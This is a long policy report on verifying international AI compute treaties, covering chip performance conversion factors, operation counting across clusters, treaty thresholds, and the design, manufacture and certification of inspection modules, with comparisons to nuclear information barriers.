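Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating text. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read nearly all the weights the model uses. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, that is 70 gigabytes. An H200 needs 14.6 milliseconds to read them and only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. An Ascend 910C needs 21.9 milliseconds to read them. A Trillium can't hold them all, so an operator would have to divide the model among at least three chips. Operators can use more of the arithmetic capacity by serving many users at once, because each reading of the weights then serves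 all of them. Training also reuses each weight many times, so TPP is a better guide to training than to inference.

Huawei's paper reports that an Ascend 910C running DeepSeek-R1 generated 1,943 tokens per second, compared with 2,325 for an H800 in results that DeepSeek had published. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with the same TPP. The Ascend delivered 84% of the H800's output with 76% of its TPP and 96% of its memory bandwidth. The two companies used different software, and Huawei chose the comparison, but the output ratio lies between the other two ratios, as one would expect for work that depends on both arithmetic and memory bandwidth.

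Number formats can widen the gap. NVIDIA's H100, H800 and H200 have circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and DeepSeek used these for much of the training of its V3 model. The Ascend 910C's 8-bit circuits handle only integers, which cover a narrower range of values. If a developer had to use 16-bit numbers on the Ascend for the same training, the chip's peak speed would be 38% of the H200's, although its TPP is 76% of the H200's. Training with integers may still be possible, since Donaghy and colleagues trained a small model that way, with some loss of accuracy.

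The speed of the links between chips does not affect TPP. The H800's NVLink connection runs at 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, against 900 for the H100. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links by reserving 20 of each GPU's 132 computing units (15%) for communication while training V3. A less skilled team might have lost more.

Because of software, a chip with a higher TPP can be slower in practice. AMD's MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, 32% higher than the H100's. But when SemiAnalysis tested both in December 2024, the H100 multiplied 16-bit matrices at about 720 trillion operations per second and the MI300X at about 620 trillion. AMD has worked on its software since then, so a conversion factor based on that test would probably now undercount the compute of AMD's chips and favor AMD's customers over NVIDIA's. Missing software stopped some of Wen and colleagues'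 test models from running on Huawei's chips at all.

### Counting operations across a cluster

A limit on the training of one model is harder to check than a limit on capacity, because thousands of chips share the work. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference while the whole building trains a single model. A developer could also present one long training run as several unrelated ones. In their flexHEG design, the interlocks on the accelerators' connections prevent this by attaching a count of past operations to the data:

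1. The operator turns each accelerator off and on again to erase its memory.
2. The interlock creates a new session number for its accelerator and sets that session's count to zero.
3. When it sends data to another accelerator, it puts its whole log in front of the data. The log lists every accelerator that could have influenced the data and the number of operations each had performed.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators that are missing from its own log. If an accelerator is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.

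The sum of the counts in the log is the number of operations that may have contributed to the data. The log keeps a separate count for each accelerator because a single running total, though simpler, can count the same operations twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single total, the first accelerator would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. Separate counts of 2,000 for the first and 1,000 for the second give the correct total of 3,000.

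Each accelerator's entry is 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would be roughly 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider that insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange. However, it would be a heavy load on short messages, which some models send in large numbers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate machines could summarise the counts for groups of accelerators. Interlocks could perhaps also send only the entries that had changed.

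During a long transfer, the accelerator may perform further operations after its interlock has sent the log but before it has sent all the data. The interlock therefore adds an allowance for these operations to the count in advance and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. During the transfer, it also holds back incoming data that could influence what remains to be sent. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because the receiver keeps the highest count for each accelerator rather than adding successive counts.

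The biggest loophole is data from outside. A developer could finish one training run, load the resulting model into a new cluster as "external data", and restart the compute count from zero. One remedy is to log a hash of all incoming data and have an auditor confirm its source. The other is to delay the data. Petrie and Aarne consider a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run, with a delay of three months before any result can enter a new run. A developer who wanted 10²⁷ operations would need ten runs. Petrie and Aarne put the total delay at 30 months, but ten runs have only nine gaps between them, so it would be 27. They think a delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop a developer from splitting a run into parallel parts. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter immediately, as long as the log kept a total.

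The design also does not count work whose results never leave the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that score well, could involve a lot of such work.

### What the count requires from each chip

Petrie and Aarne's method adds up counts from many accelerators, but it assumes that each interlock already has an accurate count for its own accelerator. They suggest three ways to get that count, and all three require different information for each vendor's chips.

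The interlock could read the chip's performance counters, if the vendor explained them and the verifier trusted them. It could scan the code that the chip runs, but it would need to decode NVIDIA's, AMD's, Google's and Huawei's instructions and determine how many times each loop repeats. It could also estimate the number of operations from power use, which would require energy measurements for every chip and number format. The work of Kimpson and colleagues on hidden computing suggests that this estimate would be imprecise unless the verifier also reran the declared work.

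The treaty would also have to define an operation. If 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally, a developer training in 8 bits reaches a cap of 10²⁶ operations in half as much time as in 16 bits. If each operation counts in proportion to its bit length, as in TPP, the developer can train for the same time in either format, but performs twice as many operations in 8 bits.

A cruder method needs only the chip's peak speed and a reliable clock. The verifier assumes that every accelerator ran at peak speed whenever it was switched on. For an H200 over 30 days, that gives 2.6 × 10²¹ 16-bit operations, two and a half times the number in the table, or 5.1 × 10²¹ if the chip might have used 8-bit numbers. The count can't be too low as long as the peak speed is right. However, honest operators would use up their allowance much faster, especially those whose chips have the lowest utilisation. This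 method would suit a new treaty better than one that depends on four vendors' counters, and the parties could replace it for each chip once they had learnt to count that chip's operations properly.

An interlock on the scale-out network would also have to treat a whole NVL72 rack or CloudMatrix 384 as a single source with one combined count.

### Where conversion factors could come from

Vendors' specifications are a natural starting point because they are free and exist for most chips. TPP already relies on them, since exporters must use the highest speed that the manufacturer advertises. Companies now want their chips to look fast, but under a treaty that limited total capacity, a vendor whose government wanted a larger fleet would have a reason to publish a low figure. Published figures can also disagree. Huawei's paper lists the Ascend 910C at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second,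 while SemiAnalysis put it at 780 trillion. The difference is less than 4%, but across a million 910Cs it equals the capacity of about 37,000 more.

Shared benchmarks measure something closer to useful work. The best known is MLPerf, run by the industry group MLCommons. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to bring a given model to a set level of quality, so fast arithmetic doesn't improve a chip's result if its software or memory can't make use of it. NVIDIA, AMD and Google have all submitted results, but Huawei has seldom taken part. Companies choose which systems to enter and have their best engineers tune them, and a result for a system with hundreds of chips may not apply to one with thousands. Vendors would also lose their motive to do well if a high score reduced the number of chips their customers could own.

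The parties could instead run their own tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which set the conditions for exporting H200s and MI325Xs to China, is a partial precedent. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory may test a sample that it chooses itself. China would be unlikely to accept an American laboratory's results under a treaty, but the list of measurements would be a reasonable first draft for the parties' own tests.

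The laboratory has to certify that the chips are at or below the stated specifications. A speed test alone can't prove this, because a vendor could limit a chip's speed during the test and raise it later with new firmware. To find the true maximum, inspectors would have to look at the hardware. The H200's peak speed, for example, comes from 132 computing units that each perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle, at 1.83 billion cycles per second. The full design has 144 units, but NVIDIA disables 12 so that it can sell chips with small defects. If it could switch those 12 back on in chips without defects, their peak speed would rise by 9%. Inspectors would need to check that the extra units were permanently disabled and that the clock could not run faster.

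To measure useful work, each side could tune the same few programs for every chip, and the treaty could use the better result for each chip. Each side would then have a reason to make the other's chips run as fast as possible, with American engineers tuning the Ascend and Chinese engineers tuning the H200. The tests should cover matrix multiplication in each number format, reading from memory, communication between chips, and at least one complete training and inference job. Nobody seems to have published such a set of tests for a treaty. Much of the work could begin with a few servers of each type, well before the two governments agree on a limit.

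Specifications that inspectors have checked are suitable for setting a limit on capacity, because capacity is the most the chips could do. Test results are suitable for a limit on useful work. If negotiators measured capacity by average test results, a country could increase its fleet's effective capacity just by improving its software after the tests.

### Treaty thresholds

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which set numerical thresholds. The strictest prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two most permissive allow up to 10²⁷. At 40% utilisation, reaching the lower limit in 30 days would take 975 H200s, and reaching the higher one would take 975,000. This thousandfold disagreement about the limit makes a dispute over whether an Ascend equals 0.76 or 0.96 of an H100 look minor.

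Such a dispute matters more once the limit is fixed. The strictest proposal would also require monitoring of clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s. By TPP, 16 H100s equal about 21 Ascend 910Cs or 17 Trilliums. By memory bandwidth, they equal about 17 Ascend 910Cs or 33 Trilliums. A server room with 20 Ascend 910Cs would therefore be monitored if the limit were based on memory bandwidth, but not if it were based on TPP.

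Two of the other proposals limit the speed of a computing cluster, one to 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other to 10²⁰. The higher limit allows about 101,000 H100s if it applies to 16-bit operations, but half as many if it applies to 8-bit ones, so a threshold needs to specify the number format.

A treaty could also limit one country's capacity relative to another's. The January 2026 export rule sets such a limit by capping the total TPP of a chip exported to China at half the total TPP of the same chip sold for use in the United States. Because the rule compares chips of the same model, it amounts to a limit on the number of chips and requires no conversion. In a treaty that compared American H200s with Chinese Ascends, the ratio would depend on the conversion factor, and both governments would fight hard over that factor.

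### Chips designed to fit under a limit

American export controls show how a chipmaker can respond when a rule sets a sharp limit for each chip. The first version, from October 2022, applied to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic and interconnect speed. NVIDIA then released the A800 and H800, which had slower interconnects but the same arithmetic speed, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. In October 2023, the US government dropped interconnect speed and adopted performance density instead. The new rule also had what Mondaq describes as a "grey zone", in which companies had to notify the government before exporting chips that stayed below the density threshold but defeated the rule's purpose.

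NVIDIA then made the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, one of the rule's thresholds, and its performance density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 threshold for chips with less TPP. Its memory bandwidth, which the rule did not limit, is 4 terabytes per second, more than the H100's 3.35. The H20 was therefore slow at training but good at running finished models. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for it.

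Aarne and Petrie find this history encouraging. They write that the 2023 rule appears to have covered the relevant chips, with smuggling replacing legal circumvention, and they see this as proof that workable definitions are possible. Their view is too optimistic for inference, given the H20, but more convincing for training, which most proposed treaties focus on.

The 2026 export rule closes the gap by setting two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. The rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it came out, so a vendor cannot design a new one to fit. A US tariff note reproduced by Gomsa (2026) goes further and defines two narrow ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. The published specifications of the H200 fall in one range and those of the MI325X in the other,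 so officials can use the two measures to pick out individual products almost as precisely as by name.

A treaty that lasts for years would have to cover new chips, so it could not rely on a fixed list of chips. Counting total capacity could remove much of the reward for designing chips just below a limit, because a chip with a TPP of 4,799 would use up almost exactly as much of a country's allowance as one with 4,800. The parties would still need a lower limit to exclude phones and laptops. Aarne and Petrie suggest a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, since a register is cheap to run and makes it easier to add stricter checks later. They think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt, provided nobody can gather large numbers of them in one place.

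The parties could also give each new chip a provisional factor, based on whichever measure ranks it highest, until both sides have tested it. The owner would then want the chip tested quickly, and a vendor would gain little by cutting TPP while raising memory bandwidth.

Aarne and Petrie expect that governments will have to renegotiate thresholds continuously, because a country that makes its own chips could start producing ones that broke the old rules. Researchers also disagree about which way the limits should move. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that thresholds must fall over time, since better algorithms let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to 10²⁴ in a little over three years to have the same effect. Aarne and Petrie's reply to this kind of objection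 is that better algorithms also help the developers with the most computing power, who would stay ahead and could use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. A treaty might therefore need to control only the moving frontier.

Their reply works if the purpose is to keep the leading developers under control, but not if it is to prevent a particular capability from existing anywhere, because smaller and smaller clusters would eventually be enough to produce it. The limit would then have to keep falling, and more types of chip would need conversion factors each time it did.

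## Designing and manufacturing a module that rival states accept

Inspectors need a device in the data centre to record whatever a treaty counts, and that device also contains chips. If it is an external module, American inspectors have to trust its maker instead of Huawei's security block. The operator worries that a module handling its customers' messages could pass them to a rival intelligence service.

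### Adapting a security design that already exists

The quickest start would be to take an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra and have experts from both countries review it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect an international body to begin with an interim standard of this kind. They also mention seL4, a small operating-system core that could run on the module's processor.

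Commercial designs are a weaker basis. Their security circuits are often too entangled with the rest of the chip for anyone else to copy them separately. Chipmakers also have little incentive to test security carefully, because they are racing to release products before their competitors and customers can seldom judge how secure a chip is.

Both states would have to trust the original designers, or at least the reviewers' ability to find anything the designers had hidden. They would also have to trust the factory. A flaw would affect every module, and a state that found the flaw might keep it secret and exploit it. The main attraction of this approach is that the review would be cheap compared with designing a new chip.

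### Designing a new module together

Suspicious states may insist on a new design, with engineers from both countries justifying each choice to one another. Aarne and Petrie think a new design matters most for the secure enclosure around the processor. Engineers can check existing software and circuit logic, sometimes with a mathematical proof, but they have no comparable way to prove that an enclosure resists tampering. The states could therefore adapt an existing processor and design only the enclosure from scratch.

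CST, a council that advises the British government on science, estimates that designing a leading-edge chip costs $50 million to $100 million. A module that mainly hashes data could use older technology and should cost less. Governments could easily pay for this, though agreeing on the design could take them much longer than funding it. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly backed, open research programme for verification hardware.

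A flaw would affect every module, as it would with an adapted design. It could also do more political damage, because each state might suspect the other's engineers of planting it.

### Checking what the factory made

Even a perfect design doesn't guarantee that the factory will make the chip it describes. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), hidden malicious circuits, known as hardware Trojans, are a greater risk during design and manufacturing than later. Cankaya and colleagues list several ways to plant one. A supplier could hide it in a block of circuitry that the designers license. The factory could change the dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor conducts, without altering the visible layout. Someone could swap the die while packaging the chip.

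Aarne and Petrie propose supervising the factory. Its machines could make another design only with an international official's permission, and each bloc would have representatives on site. Chips would go to randomly chosen laboratories for testing, and finished modules would go to randomly chosen customers. Inspectors would pick about one finished device in 1,000 for much more thorough tests, including detailed imaging of the chip. If the factory slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. With ten doctored devices, the chance would be 1%.

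Inspectors who pick a doctored device may still fail to recognise it. Cankaya writes that changes to the dopants are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The workshop notes *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* assume that the most thorough analysis may destroy the chip, in which case inspectors couldn't install it afterwards.

Sampling therefore protects mainly against large-scale cheating. Random allocation helps more against a few doctored modules, because the cheater can't choose which data centres receive them.

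*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose failure would do the most harm, and suggests that neutral third parties carry them out. A treaty module would need the strictest checks. Even if two states accepted that a neutral inspector was competent, they might still doubt that any inspector could find everything.

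### Pairing processors from rival blocs

A third approach assumes that either side's chip may be compromised. Aarne and Petrie describe a module with two processors that follow the same specification, one designed and made by each bloc. The module accepts an output only if both processors produce it, so a backdoor in one chip is useless unless the other has a matching one. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the module too, as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude.

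The states would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs and the enclosure that protects it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. In their example, this would raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. For a $30,000 accelerator, the overhead would be $3,000 instead of $1,500.

In their example, the device locks down if the two processors' outputs don't match. Either bloc could then stop the other's accelerators by making its processor give a wrong answer. Accidental faults would also be about twice as common as with one processor, because either could fail. A treaty that needed only evidence could avoid these shutdowns by having a mismatch raise an alarm while the accelerator kept working.

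In another version, each bloc builds the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so it has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but probably not for processors, because a deliberate flaw in the part that handles operating licences might let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

### A separate device for each side

In Cankaya and colleagues' gateway, each state relies only on devices it supplied itself, rather than on a shared processor. The two states jointly inspect the simple optical parts that connect these devices. For example, an inspector can examine the joined fibres of a splitter under a microscope. Cankaya suggests making the optical parts easy to replace, so that either side can remove one without notice and send it to a laboratory.

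Suppose Chinese inspectors are monitoring an American data centre, and a model there answers a customer's question. The answer would travel through the gateway as follows:

1. Before the answer arrives, the operator's device and the inspectors' device each choose a list of random numbers and commit to it. They then reveal both lists and combine them, so neither side controls the result.
2. The answer reaches the gateway in unencrypted packets. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each header where the operator could hide a message, such as port numbers, using the agreed random numbers where it needs them. It sends the packets on at fixed times. Both sides check its output through splitters.
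3. The inspectors' hash processor reads the contents and produces one hash for each group of packets, for example every 150.
4. The hash leaves on a single fibre, and a splitter gives the operator a copy. The operator calculates the same hash from its own record of the traffic. If the two differ, the inspectors' device is either faulty or sending something it shouldn't.
5. The hash passes through a re-timer that belongs to the operator. The re-timer converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the shape or colour of the pulses. It also controls when the hash leaves, so the inspectors' device can't signal through small delays.
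6. Another splitter sends a copy of the re-timer's output back to the inspectors' hash processor, which checks that the operator has not changed the hash.
7. Both sides store the hash and note when it arrived. The operator also stores the answer.

The operator needs a careful index to find the answers covered by each hash. If two answers took up 120 and 70 packets, the first hash would cover all of one answer and the first 30 packets of the other, so the operator would need both answers to reproduce that hash.

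Hashing 100 packets together also protects customers, because it makes guessing the packets' contents from the hash infeasible. If each hash covered a packet with a single token, the inspectors could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month.

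To check a hash later, the inspectors send a request over a one-way link. At least three small computer clusters in an isolated room then rerun the computation. Each state trusts one cluster, and a third party trusts another. The clusters release a short result only if their outputs match, and that result leaves through the same kind of splitters and re-timer.

This arrangement still requires a lot of trust in physical security. The hash processor reads the operator's traffic, and the clusters handle model weights and customer data, so a rival's hardware would process American secrets inside an American building. Cankaya writes that a leak of even a few bits from the clusters could matter, but that the clusters might fill only three racks, which guards could watch very closely. Radio signals or the power supply could carry information past the splitters, and Cankaya has not settled how to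 power or install the clusters securely.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design in which the verifier's device records only encrypted traffic, so a rival's device on the network link would never read the messages. The verifier picks outputs at random and tests how well a permitted computation predicts them, because an output that is easy to predict can carry little smuggled information.

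### When the devices disagree

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failed check. If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, the operator has failed outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the work or the equipment may be at fault, so the two sides have to investigate. If the clusters disagree, no result leaves the room and the disagreement leads to an investigation.

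A dishonest maker could exploit this last rule by programming its cluster to give a wrong answer whenever a particular secret bit was 1. The missing result would reveal the bit. The states would need to agree in advance on how many wrong answers to tolerate.

The operator can also send signals by faking breakdowns. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 96 real hardware failures a day. By choosing where each failure interrupts an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, an operator could send about 13 bits per failure, or 1,250 bits a day, enough for a short text message. The tolerance in inexact recomputation is far more dangerous because, at about 0.1 bits per token, a data centre of that size running at full capacity could leak a terabyte in under three days. The gateway therefore works much better with exact replay.

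The accelerators can keep running during any of these disputes. The active warden is the weak point because all traffic passes through it, so a breakdown would cut the connection. Other researchers have built a warden that handles 100 gigabits per second on a programmable network switch, while Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation reached about 39 megabits per second. Nobody seems to have built one in the fixed circuits of an FPGA, the option Cankaya would prefer for a treaty.

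Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. For a real site with 100,000 GPUs, they estimate that hard drives to store a year of outgoing traffic would cost the operator about €22.5 million, or €225 per GPU, which they consider a high estimate. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept verification only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

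| Arrangement | What both states must trust | Result of a fault or disagreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted design | The original designers, the reviewers and the factory | A flaw affects every module | Review and testing of an existing design |
| New joint design | The joint team and the factory | A flaw affects every module, and each state may blame the other | Up to $50–100 million for the chip design |
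| Paired processors | The comparison mechanism and its enclosure | The accelerator may lock down | Overhead of perhaps 10% instead of 5% |
| Separate devices | The optical parts, seals and guards | The states investigate while the accelerators keep running | Ideally under 1% of the monitored hardware |

### Nuclear information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a very similar problem since the early 1990s. They may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that could show this would also reveal how the weapon works. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only "pass" or "fail". MacArthur, Hauck and Thron write in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both parties need to trust it. The host needs to know that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors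 need to know that the host can't fake the result.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of research on such measurements had produced prototypes but no viable, widely accepted system. Most projects aimed for simplicity but ended up with complicated electronics. One American system, built for an initiative with Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP.

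The closest thing to a jointly designed module came from Britain and Norway, which began developing an information barrier together in 2007, according to a working paper published by the United Nations (2010). Høibråten (2011) explains in *NWS and NNWS* that they agreed on a design and each built a prototype from cheap commercial parts. It showed a green light if it detected the right material and a red one if it didn't. They tested it in an exercise where Norway played a nuclear state and Britain sent the inspectors, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. This shows that two countries can design a simple device together. But Britain and Norway are allies, no real warhead was involved, and Høibråten still warned that checking the equipment to both sides' satisfaction could be elaborate.

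Inspectors used much simpler electronics under New START, the US–Russian treaty that entered into force in 2011. The treaty allowed only basic neutron detectors with commercial counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Inspectors tested the detectors with a known radiation source but hardly checked the counters' software for tampering.

Kütt and Glaser responded to this history by building an information barrier around an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has only about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. The chip's designers in the 1970s could hardly have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection decades later. The prototype could distinguish between slightly different radiation sources in two to three minutes.

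The same approach wouldn't work for network traffic. The Apple IIe system can record at most 20,000 radiation events per second, while a 400-gigabit link can carry up to 595 million packets per second, about 30,000 times as many. A treaty module therefore needs modern electronics, though its designers can still keep the number of circuits small.

Other nuclear researchers have tried to keep the secret away from the electronics. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment that sends neutrons through the object and a filter whose composition the inspectors don't know. The detector records only the combined effect, which reveals very little about the object. The AI gateway makes more limited use of physics, because its splitters control who receives the data but do not disguise it.

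The nuclear record is strong evidence that rival states won't quickly agree on shared electronics. It is weaker evidence that they never could, since past treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers and never required a device for checking warheads. An AI module's output is also much easier to check than a radiation detector's. Radiation arrives at random, so two detectors can record different counts even if nobody has tampered with them. A hash of the same data is identical on every processor that computes it correctly, so the operator can check every bit that the inspectors' device sends.

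### Whether the states need a shared processor

Cankaya cites a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system, and recommends that researchers give very low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful, and think states could set up a basic version of a trusted flexHEG system fairly quickly and make it very secure given enough time.

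For collecting evidence over the next few years, Cankaya has the better argument. The operator can confirm that a hash is correct without knowing anything about the chip that produced it, whereas trusting a shared processor depends on an inspection that nobody knows how to complete. The two positions are also closer than they sound. Aarne and Petrie already assume that either of their paired processors may be untrustworthy, and Cankaya replaces the shared comparison mechanism with a separate comparison by each side.

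A shared processor is still better at enforcement, because it can stop a forbidden job before it finishes, while the inspectors' hash processor can only record what happened. If each side's device could block traffic, either state could stop the other's work, which is the same problem that paired processors have.

A processor in a sealed enclosure might also need fewer guards than an optical system, which fails if someone runs a cable around it. This advantage will probably stay small for some time, since Aarne and Petrie expect inspectors to check the first enclosures regularly for tampering. Governments that want only verification could therefore start with separate devices while researchers keep working on a shared processor for agreements that require enforcement.

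### Who could make the parts

Separate devices are attractive partly because each country could buy its own, but few countries could make every part. Under Cankaya's strict standard, a country can trust only chips that it made and assembled at home.

AMD and Altera, both American, are the main suppliers of large FPGAs. But TSMC, a contract manufacturer with most of its factories in Taiwan, makes AMD's FPGAs, so a module built around one would fail Cankaya's test even for American inspectors. Intel, which has factories in the United States, makes some of Altera's. In China, Pango and Fudan Microelectronics sell FPGAs, though their largest are less powerful than AMD's. A third party could buy from NanoXplore in France or Cologne Chip in Germany, which are much smaller companies.

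American export controls keep SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, from buying the most advanced equipment, but making a hash processor may not require it. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate of hashing speed on the Virtex-7, an early-2010s FPGA made with 28-nanometre technology, which SMIC also offers. One copy of the hashing circuit handles about 34 gigabits per second, so a 400-gigabit-per-second link needs twelve copies.

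Optical transceivers, which convert light to electrical signals, are a harder problem. Chinese companies such as Innolight and Eoptolink are among the largest suppliers, and American data centres buy from them. The fastest transceivers also contain signal processors, most of which come from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, so each country depends on the other. Cankaya writes that securing the supply of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country has to trust them. Older 100-gigabit transceivers with slower lanes don't need them, which is another reason to begin at the edge of the data centre. Splitters are much easier, since companies in many countries make them and both sides can inspect them.

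Assembly is unlikely to limit production. Foxconn and Quanta in Taiwan, Celestica in Canada and Flex, which sells server management cards, all build electronics in large numbers. For separate devices, though, each state would probably want its own workers to do the final assembly.

Export rules could hinder inspections. The United States requires a licence to send China an FPGA whose high-speed links can together carry 500 gigabits per second or more in one direction. An FPGA with just enough links for a 400-gigabit module would stay below that limit, but one for an 800-gigabit module would not. American inspectors who took their own modules to a Chinese data centre would be exporting them, so the treaty would need an exemption. Each state would also have to assume the other might take its modules apart, and would probably avoid sending its best technology.

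### How many modules

The number of modules depends mainly on where they are installed. The table compares three arrangements for the 20.2 million accelerators that Epoch AI counted. It assumes that each accelerator costs $30,000 and that each module uses one FPGA costing $4,000, the price Cankaya and colleagues give for a suitable chip.

| Placement | Calculation | Modules | Cost of the FPGAs | Share of the accelerators' price |
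|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per accelerator | 20,200,000 ÷ 1 | 20,200,000 | $80.8 billion | 13% |
| One per 72-chip rack | 20,200,000 ÷ 72 | 280,556 | $1.12 billion | 0.19% |
| One per 256-chip pod | 20,200,000 ÷ 256 | 78,907 | $316 million | 0.05% |

A module for every accelerator would exceed Cankaya's 10% limit even without the cost of transceivers, circuit boards and enclosures. A factory line making 1,000 modules a day would take 55 years to produce them all. The same line could supply every rack in about nine months and every pod in 79 days. Even supplying only the pods would take far more devices than existing systems use, since the German stock exchange monitors its network with 60 comparable devices.

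Using fewer modules means covering less of the traffic. Cankaya's earlier estimates imply that a 256-GPU pod exchanges up to about 77 gigabits per second with the outside, which one module on a 100-gigabit link could handle. But the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack have 28,800 gigabits per second of scale-out bandwidth. One module per rack or pod is enough only if the job runs entirely inside it, as it often can when a model is answering questions. For a training run across many pods, inspectors would need to sample the links between pods or enclose the whole cluster. Monitoring at the edge of the data centre, with 150 FPGAs for every 200,000 GPUs, would take about 15,150 FPGAs for the world's fleet.

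Inspectors need to examine a larger share of small production runs. If they took one pod module in 1,000, they would examine only 79. If 1% of the modules were doctored, that sample would have about a 55% chance of including one. As with false records, a 95% chance would take about 300 checks, and the factory would have to replace the modules that inspectors took apart.

If each state supplied the modules for the other's data centres, China would have to make many more than the United States. The United States would need to make 4,375 pod modules for the 1.12 million accelerators that Epoch AI attributes to China. China would need to make about 61,300, 14 times as many, if the treaty covered all of the other 15.7 million accelerators that Epoch AI traced to known companies, most of them American. American export controls are meant to hold back the chip industry that would have to produce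 these modules.

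## Certifying suppliers and recognising each other's tests

Tens of thousands of modules would probably come from several suppliers, and both states would have to decide which products to allow. A conformance test checks whether a module follows the published specification. A laboratory might send the module a million known packets and compare its hashes with the correct ones. In a security evaluation, the laboratory tries to defeat the module, for example by extracting its private key, loading unsigned firmware or opening the case without leaving marks. Even if a design passes both, the unit delivered to a data centre may be a doctored copy, so inspectors also need an acceptance check. They compare the unit's seals, firmware and perhaps an X-ray image with those of approved units.

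A module with a backdoor can pass every conformance test, because the backdoor may do nothing until a particular secret packet arrives. Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for flexHEG. A laboratory could measure some of them, such as added cost, power use and network delay. For others, such as resistance to physical attack, it can only report which attacks it tried and how far they got.

### FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria

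FIPS 140-3 is the standard that American and Canadian federal agencies use for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts, signs and hashes data. The US standards agency NIST runs the scheme with a Canadian partner. Most of the requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. FIPS 140-3 has four security levels, and the highest requires an enclosure that detects attempts to break in from any direction.

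NIST's *Modules In Process* describes how a product gets its certificate. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documents. The laboratory tests the module, then sends the programme a report and a signed letter recommending approval. Government reviewers check the report and send back comments, which the laboratory answers, sometimes after further tests. When both sides have finished a final review, the programme publishes the certificate.

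The whole process can take 18 to 30 months and cost more than $200,000, according to ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*. That estimate assumes a queue of nearly two years for government review, which seems to have shrunk since. In autumn 2025, the programme had 236 modules and an estimated staff of about 15 to handle them, according to slides from a testing laboratory (Lawlor, 2025). By 24 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* was down to 182. Eight of the 12 modules waiting for a reviewer had waited less than a month, and the other four came from one manufacturer, SK hynix.

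The review itself still takes months. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and reviewers were still dealing with comments on it in late November. Laboratory testing can take even longer. NIST's *IUT List*, which covers modules still in the laboratory, includes a Beijing company's entry dating from June 2024. It also lists parts similar to those a treaty module would need, such as AMD's programmable Versal chips, Amazon's Nitro networking module and a device that captures network packets. But a certificate would cover only their cryptographic functions, not whether they record every packet.

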